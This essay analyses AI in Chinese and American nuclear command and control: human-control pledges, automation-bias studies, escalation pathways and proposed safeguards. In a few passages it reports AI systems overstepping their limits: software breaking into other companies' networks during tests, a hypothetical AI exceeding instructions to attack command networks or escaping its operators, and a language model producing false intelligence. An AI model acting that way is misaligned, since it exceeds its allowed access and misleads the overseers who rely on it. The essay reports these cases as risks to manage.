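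China's later paper for the same forum, from 2022, may define unacceptable weapons narrowly. It describes a weapon that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one that could be switched off would be acceptable. In 2024, Saalman reports, China argued for a legal ban on unacceptable weapons and measures to reduce the risks of the rest. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four, China was one of 11 countries that abstained.

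In its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, China asked all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The initiative contains no rule for nuclear weapons.

China made its more specific promise in talks with the United States. Officials from the two countries held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two leaders had publicly applied the principle to nuclear use. It was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. Saalman notes that what China means by the term remains unclear.

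China has kept more distance from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Saalman writes that China did not endorse the 2023 Call to Action, although news reports that year counted China among its supporters. China sent a delegation to the 2024 summit but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, which emphasises human control over nuclear use. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same nuclear principle with Biden, so China probably objected to the forum or to other parts of the text. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also declined to sign.

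China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that in military uses of AI, humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The official English version introduces the term "human primacy". Saalman sees this as a return to the vaguer language of 2021, because the passage does not single out nuclear weapons.

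That change does not withdraw the 2024 promise. The passage covers military AI in general, and its "relevant" systems could easily include nuclear weapons. China may also have seen no reason to repeat a statement negotiated with an American president who had left office. But the white paper discusses nuclear weapons at length elsewhere, so China could have repeated the promise there if its leadership had wanted to make it permanent.

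### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Neither account mentions a new rule for nuclear weapons. A working channel could still help Beijing judge whether an intrusion was deliberate if, for example, an American program accidentally entered a Chinese military network.

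On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI, though some coverage of the summit has conflated the declaration with the separate remarks about AI. The declaration's four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The last repeats that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

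Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the phrase about nuclear war in 1985, and the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Croucher's scathing commentary *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) points out that the new dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders announced no arms control negotiations. China has long refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller. Still, if the three countries hold the dialogue, it would be a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command.

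Trump and Xi discussed AI at their own meeting that day. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a CNBC interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

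The Chinese account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should cooperate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military AI. It presents this statement as Xi's own view, but describes an action plan for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report makes the same distinction.

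The only detailed account comes from Bessent, an American finance minister, and it does not name nuclear weapons. He may well have described a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise. "Involved" could mean anything from giving the order to watching a screen, and nobody has said which military actions count as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Trump had also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), which makes a detailed international rule less likely while he is in office.

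### How does the American promise differ?

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, so the United States does not rely on a committee to prevent a mistake either. Its promise about AI is more precise than China's. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, commits the country to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the steps before the decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022.

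American policy also has gaps. Saalman notes that the United States requires "human judgement" rather than "human control" for conventional weapons, which raises the question of which standard applies to a system that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In 2023 Washington also dropped a line on human control of nuclear weapons from its Political Declaration on military AI before opening it to other countries. Congress later said in the defence law for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. By February 2026 the Trump administration had not published a nuclear review to confirm or replace the 2022 review.

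| Statement | Names nuclear weapons? | What humans must control | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's UN paper, 2021 | No | "Relevant weapon systems" | Not mentioned |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| China's white paper, 2025 (AI passage) | No | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not mentioned |
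| Xi in Shenzhen, 2026 | No | AI in general | Not mentioned |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026 | No | "Major military actions" | Unclear |

### What would a person still control?

Suppose a Chinese warning program reports a 94 per cent chance that American missiles are on their way. A second program recommends three responses and estimates how many Chinese missiles each would save. Xi has four minutes to decide, and he picks one of the three responses. This would satisfy the 2024 statement, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons. But engineers set the threshold for the alarm, a program selected the options he saw, and the software's running time determined how long he had to think. If waiting was not among the options, he might not notice that it was missing. Language models have shown a similar limitation in simulated crises, since none of those in the King's College London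 study ever gave way.

Leaders have always depended on machines for warning, but an officer can usually check what a radar detected and cannot check a neural network's output in the same way. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry about AI shortening the time for decisions. Yuan also separates the degree of human control from whether an AI system has become a single point of failure, since a conscientious leader could control the launch decision and still rely on one faulty program.

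Some Chinese scholars think that AI would improve human decisions. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that it could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. A 2018 Tsinghua University report similarly argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rival countries do not trust each other. Both could be right about a system that works as designed. If the system fails, whether a person adds any protection depends on how people treat a machine's advice.

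### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

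Nuclear forces often require two people to act together, but this may not help much against automation bias. In a follow-up study, *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared how people working alone and crews of two used an automated aid. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not help them notice what the aid had missed.

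The effect on a warning system could be large. Suppose an officer accepts 65 of every 100 false alarms, the rate at which the students accepted wrong advice. A second officer who judged each alarm independently would cut the number getting through to about 42 (0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42), but one who shared the first officer's trust in the program would let all 65 through.

A more recent study comes closer to a decision to use force. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians. The participants then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot gave advice, which was random, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in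 the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

People differ in how much they trust machines, however. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China. Participants identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has taken one short course on AI may therefore be a worse check on a warning program than either a sceptic or an expert.

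None of these studies tested Chinese nuclear officers, and a student in a simulator has much less reason to hesitate than someone who might start a nuclear war. People can also reject a machine's warning, as Petrov did in 1983. But professional crews have made this kind of mistake with lives at stake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after their systems wrongly indicated an attack. The crews had the authority to hold fire but very little time to decide.

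### What would a better pledge contain?

The simplest improvement would be for China to adopt the American wording, which promises human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. But even that wording does not specify what the human must be able to do, so an officer pressing "confirm" on a merged warning would satisfy it.

A 2023 bill in the US Congress, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have set a more exact limit by barring the government from using an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one. It did not become law, and it would have left the use of AI in early warning largely unrestricted. Saalman suggests that governments should organize their talks around specific AI functions, such as early warning or navigation, because technical reports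 reveal more about these than official policy does.

A pledge that followed that approach could deal with warning, advice and launch separately. For warning, it could include the safeguards Richter and Tom suggest, which are to show each sensor's result on its own and treat a merged score only as advice. For advice, it could require any list of options to include waiting. For launch, it could require people to take a physical step that software could not perform.

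Checking such promises would be very hard. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but they cannot show which program is running in a bunker or whether an officer understands it. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the country, and what they learned could help an enemy jam or deceive the warning system. Even after a thorough inspection, engineers could install different software. A physical launch switch is easier to demonstrate, but the host country could hide a second circuit that bypasses it.

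Verification matters more for a pledge about warning and advice than for a promise that humans will make the final decision. China has little to gain from secretly breaking the promise about the final decision, because no leader wants to lose control of his own nuclear weapons, and the Chinese Communist Party wants it less than most. It would have more reason to cheat on warning and advice, where faster software might save missiles from being destroyed and nobody abroad would notice the change. A pledge about those stages would therefore be the most useful but also the hardest to trust.

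Governments could start with measures that reveal fewer secrets. China and the United States could explain in general terms which nuclear tasks they keep free of AI, compare how they train officers to question a machine's output, or practise together how to handle a false alarm in an invented country. They could do this in the dialogue announced in September. China could also repeat the 2024 sentence in its own official documents. It would lose nothing by doing so and would remove the doubt the white paper created.

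## How could these uses of AI make nuclear war more likely?

Even if people make every launch decision, AI could make nuclear war more likely by changing what they fear and what they believe is happening. Analysts describe three main dangers: an arms race, a conventional attack that looks like the start of a nuclear one, and false data that misleads leaders. Each danger leads to war only if every step in a chain of events happens. If a chain has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 3 per cent chance of happening (0.5⁵). Nobody knows the real odds, but some steps are clearly less likely than others, and some are easier to block.

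### An arms race driven by fear

The arms-race argument has five steps:

1. American sensors and AI get better at finding Chinese missiles.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that too few missiles would survive to retaliate.
3. China builds more warheads, prepares to launch on warning and avoids arms limits.
4. American leaders see a bid for parity or a first-strike force, and add weapons, sensors and defences.
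5. In a crisis, each side is quicker to believe that the other is about to attack.

In the 2018 Tsinghua University report that Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset the balance without being able to destroy a country's whole nuclear force, because it would only need to make that country's retaliation less credible. Leaders who doubted their own deterrent would then feel more pressure to strike first, or would develop more dangerous weapons. Chen and Zhu thought the resulting race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI. Yuan adds that major powers will seek the ability to find each other's missiles even if they have no plan to strike first, because they do not trust each other's intentions.

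A small drop in the share of warheads that survive an attack can require a much larger arsenal. Suppose China wants 20 warheads to land, one in ten survives an attack, and half of the survivors get through missile defences. China would need 400 warheads. If the attacker got better at finding them and only one in 20 survived, China would need 800. American planners could see the extra 400, but they could not tell whether China expected to lose them or wanted them for a more ambitious strategy.

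How far the race goes depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side adds half as many warheads as the other has just added, a Chinese increase of 100 leads to 50 more American warheads, then 25 more Chinese ones, and so on. The race ends with about 133 extra Chinese warheads and 67 extra American ones. The race would continue indefinitely if each side added as many warheads as the other had just added.

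AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect stronger responses where AI is involved. Countries have often tolerated being behind their rivals. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and China has deterred the United States with about a sixth as many warheads. But many policymakers think that coming second in AI means losing, perhaps permanently. They also cannot count a rival's algorithms the way they could count its ships, which leaves more room for exaggeration.

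Chinese researchers' fears about their missiles are well documented, and the New York Times review suggests that these fears could make China less willing to limit its arsenal, according to Noude. Noude also notes that China is spreading out its forces and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. But if Zhang is right that China settled the size of its new force in 2015 and 2016, AI is at most another reason to keep building.

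The last step, from a larger arsenal to war, is the weakest, because extra warheads do not cause a war by themselves and a force that can survive an attack gives Chinese leaders less reason to fire early. Launch on warning is more directly dangerous than a larger arsenal because a false alarm could start a war.

### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

A conventional war could become nuclear by mistake in the following way:

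1. The United States and China fight a conventional war in which AI helps to choose targets.
2. An American attack hits something that also serves China's nuclear forces.
3. Chinese sensors and software report an attack on those forces.
4. Chinese leaders conclude that a disarming attack has begun.
5. They use their nuclear weapons before they can lose them.

Strategists call the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. According to Yuan, it can happen when the two kinds of weapon share a base, when one missile can carry either kind of warhead, or when both forces use the same command network. Jamestown reports that Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, warned in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces.

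AI makes this danger worse mainly by increasing the pace of attacks. AI Frontiers reports that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, officers have little time to check whether a radar has a second purpose. The country under attack must also work out which of several hundred explosions a day threaten its nuclear forces.

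The United States could make the same mistake about China. Yuan writes that Chinese experts have weighed the benefits and risks of striking first at American satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, particularly in a war over Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts have also suggested using large numbers of cheap unmanned submarines to watch narrow passages, follow missile submarines and keep them out of certain areas. Others reply that no navy could deploy enough of them. But if the United States lost a warning satellite and contact with a missile submarine on the same day, its president would struggle to tell whether China was attacking the American nuclear deterrent.

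A computer intrusion could cause the same confusion before any shooting starts. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that an AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions and attack a nuclear command network, leaving the other government unsure whether anyone had ordered the attack. In the same article, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a scenario in which a defensive program responds automatically to suspicious activity, and a rival mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates.

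Such an accident is plausible. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed tests in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. Nuclear command networks should be much harder to enter.

### An illustration: a war over Taiwan

This example is invented to show how the errors could build on each other, and is not a forecast. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan has become a war, and China has fired conventional DF-26 missiles at an American air base on Guam. The American president has authorised strikes on the launchers, though some presidents would refuse to. One valley contains 12 launchers that look alike, four of which have nuclear missions.

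| When | What happens | What AI reports | What leaders infer | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | American satellites find the launchers | To the Americans: 12 conventional launchers | The strike carries no nuclear risk | An officer who knows that the unit also has nuclear missions |
| Day 1, noon | American missiles destroy eight launchers and a large radar | To the Chinese: a 65 per cent chance of a disarming attack | The United States is attacking China's nuclear forces | An officer who asks what else could explain the losses |
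| Day 2 | China moves warheads to its surviving launchers | To the Americans: nuclear convoys leaving storage | China is about to use nuclear weapons | An analyst who asks whether China is protecting its missiles |
| Day 3 | American leaders consider striking the convoys | To the Americans: 90 per cent of the convoys located | A strike could prevent a nuclear attack | A president who asks what the other 10 per cent would do |

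If the Americans destroy eight of the 12 launchers at random, they have only a 1 in 495 chance of missing all four nuclear ones.

The Chinese program's estimate of a 65 per cent chance of a disarming attack depends on an assumption that its designers made long before the war. Suppose that before the strikes, the chance of a disarming attack was 1 in 50, and that losses like these would occur in 90 per cent of such attacks. The estimate comes to 65 per cent if the same losses would occur in only 1 per cent of conventional campaigns, as the designers assumed. But in a war where American forces are hunting DF-26s, such losses might occur in 30 per cent of conventional campaigns, and the chance of a disarming attack would then be only 6 per cent. More accurate sensors would not correct the designers' assumption.

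Chinese officers could also check their infrared satellites. If these had detected no launches of American nuclear missiles, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because bombers and cruise missiles are much harder to detect this way.

Even if Chinese leaders believed the program, they would have strong reasons not to fire. A nuclear attack would invite retaliation from a much larger arsenal, and China would still have launchers elsewhere. The decision to fire is therefore the least likely step. The misunderstanding on Day 2 is much easier to imagine, because China would move its missiles to protect them in the same way it would before firing them.

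### False data that AI amplifies

Leaders could also go wrong without any attack, if AI turned a false item into an apparently well-supported one:

1. A program invents a fact, or an enemy plants one.
2. Other programs copy it into summaries and databases.
3. Officers mistake the copies for independent confirmation.
4. The claim reaches leaders as established intelligence.
5. Leaders act on it before anyone traces its origin.

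Much of this reportedly happened to the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military and placed parts of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Biddle, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a description of the report as "entirely false".

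The account comes from CNN's unnamed sources. Biddle's title exaggerates, because the operation did not go ahead and boarding one ship would have been far from nuclear war. The incident is still the best available evidence for this chain, because several people apparently passed the error along and it nearly led to the use of force against a nuclear power. The error occurred without an enemy planting anything and while a person was supervising the model.

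According to Noude, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of the danger that AI would amplify false data. Noude's account of the New York Times review does not name the institutes or explain their reasoning. The analysis is evidence of concern, but it does not show that the PLA has encountered the problem in practice.

In April 2025, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, a Beijing think tank, listed several ways that AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation. Yuan cites the work in describing how an enemy might "contaminate" the data a program learns from. Like the tampered warhead detector, a recognition program could then learn to ignore any launcher with a particular marking.

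Amplification happens because repeats of a single report can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 100 of being true, and each independent report triples those odds. One report raises the claim's probability to about 3 per cent. If five programs repeat that report and an analyst counts them as five independent sources, the odds rise 243-fold (3⁵) and the claim seems about 71 per cent likely. If the analyst traced all five back to the same source, the estimate would return to about 3 per cent.

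Leaders can also see false material directly, without an intelligence service in between. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. But a false report is much less likely to start a nuclear war than to cause a smaller clash. Before firing, leaders would probably look for physical signs of an attack, such as a heat signal and a matching radar track, which are harder to forge than a document or video. The danger is greatest if the false report arrives during a crisis and seems to explain a real alarm.

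### The case that AI makes deterrence safer

AI could also interrupt these chains, as some of the Chinese writers who warn about it argue. Zhang Dongdong, an academic at Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable, and also expected it to make nuclear command systems work better. If a program analyzes an alarm in one minute instead of five, leaders have four more minutes to check it.

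Better concealment could lower the risk even more, because it reduces the need to act quickly. Suppose China has 100 missiles in silos and 100 on mobile launchers, and its leaders think 40 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack. Suppose also that an attack would destroy all but ten of the silo missiles. If only ten mobile missiles also survived, waiting for proof of an attack would leave China with 20, so its leaders would feel pressure to fire on warning. If better concealment let 60 mobile missiles survive, waiting would leave China with 70, and its leaders could treat the alarm as a possible mistake.

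The Tsinghua authors suggested that strengthening silos, deceiving the enemy's recognition programs and attacking its detection equipment could reduce the instability that AI causes. The first two measures would reduce the pressure to fire early, but attacking detection equipment could start the kind of escalation in the Taiwan example. The authors accepted that such measures could deepen the security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe.

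Distrust of AI is another source of stability. Yuan finds that Chinese analysts have little trust in AI for nuclear command and treat human intervention as central. They also broadly agree that no nuclear-armed state has shown a clear intention to apply AI or autonomy to the weapons themselves. They are generally confident that deterrence will hold, because nuclear powers work so hard to harden, hide and duplicate their forces. AI Frontiers adds that AI is less useful in nuclear war than in conventional war, because the targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

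Distrust of AI should also restrain an attacker. Even a program that almost always finds any given launcher is unlikely to find all of them at once, and a president would need extraordinary confidence in it to risk exposing American cities to retaliation.

According to Yuan, Zhang Dongdong also warned that AI could shorten decision time and produce wrong assessments from scarce or biased data, and that neither side could predict what the other's systems would do. The two views are compatible because the effect of AI depends on whether it helps the side hiding its forces more than the side searching for them, and on whether leaders use the time it saves to check information or to fire sooner.

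Better concealment is a stronger reason for optimism than better warning, because dispersed launchers are hard to hit even when an attacker has seen them. Published Chinese research on warning emphasizes speed over independent checks.

### Do human choices matter more than AI?

AI Frontiers argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. It also argues that AI will not start one itself, and that public debate has focused on the wrong danger.

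The speed argument is the least convincing of the three as a claim about AI. A hypersonic glide vehicle can avoid detection for longer than a ballistic missile, which AI Frontiers says could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. But the vehicle avoids detection mostly because it flies low and manoeuvres, which it can do without AI.

Its stronger point is that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, American officials raised many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to discard them. If software produced a list of options within seconds and leaders had only minutes to choose, they would be more likely to act on a bad first idea.

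The false report about the Chinese ship also fits this view. A person asked for it, others circulated it, and commanders planned the interception. But the language model was also part of the cause, because it supplied the claim that made their choices seem reasonable. A rule that humans must make the final decision would not have prevented this, because humans were already making the decisions.

Governments can also choose whether to prepare for such mistakes. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into serious talks about nuclear risks. Yuan points out that Washington and Beijing have had no comparable shock. From 1998 to 2015, they developed a few measures to build confidence between their militaries, but their nuclear discussions have mostly been unofficial.

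### Which measures would break which chain?

The measures below would interrupt different steps in these chains. Some come from proposals by Sisson and Jiang, and others follow from how the chains work.

| Measure | Step it would interrupt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and disperse launchers better | Arms race: fear that too few missiles would survive | Dispersal in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack |
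| Agree limits on warheads and missile defences | Arms race: each side's response to the other | China's arsenal is much smaller |
| Require senior approval for strikes on dual-capable missiles and warning radars | Mistaken attack: hitting nuclear forces | The attacker may not know which targets are nuclear |
| Let only humans start cyberattacks on nuclear command | Mistaken attack: an intrusion that nobody ordered | Neither side could check compliance |
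| Show each sensor's result separately and ask for other explanations | Mistaken attack: the wrong conclusion | Officers may have only minutes |
| Trace every claim to its original source | False data: copies that look like confirmation | Agencies keep their sources secret, even from each other |
| Set up a military hotline for AI incidents | Mistaken attack and false data: acting before checking | The other side may not answer |

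Jiang would go further than Sisson's limit on cyberattacks and bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the term for very different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Yuan says China has promoted agreements against using AI-enabled weapons to attack other countries' strategic assets, but China has not said how anyone would verify them.

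The AI incident hotline announced in September has made the most progress, though not much. It came without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the American government were slowing talks on the separate memorandum about military crises.

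Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer a call in time. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Freeman wrote in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. An answer that late would be useless during a missile warning, when leaders have minutes, but it could still help in a slower crisis like the Taiwan example, which unfolds over three days.

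A message can also be useful without a reply. The United States could announce that a strike on a DF-26 unit was conventional and limited. A government planning a disarming attack would send the same message, so Chinese leaders would believe it only if their own sensors supported it. A government admitting that an AI program had escaped its operators' control would be more believable if it gave the other side technical details that let them find and remove the program.

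Measures that affect the final decision to use nuclear weapons protect against all three chains. Suppose that in 100 crises, leaders consider using nuclear weapons 20 times: five because of the arms race, ten because of a mistaken attack and five because of false data. If they fire in one case out of ten, there are two nuclear wars. Halving the number of mistaken attacks would prevent half a war on average. Giving leaders forces that can survive an attack and time to check the warning would prevent twice as many wars if it halved the chance that they fire.
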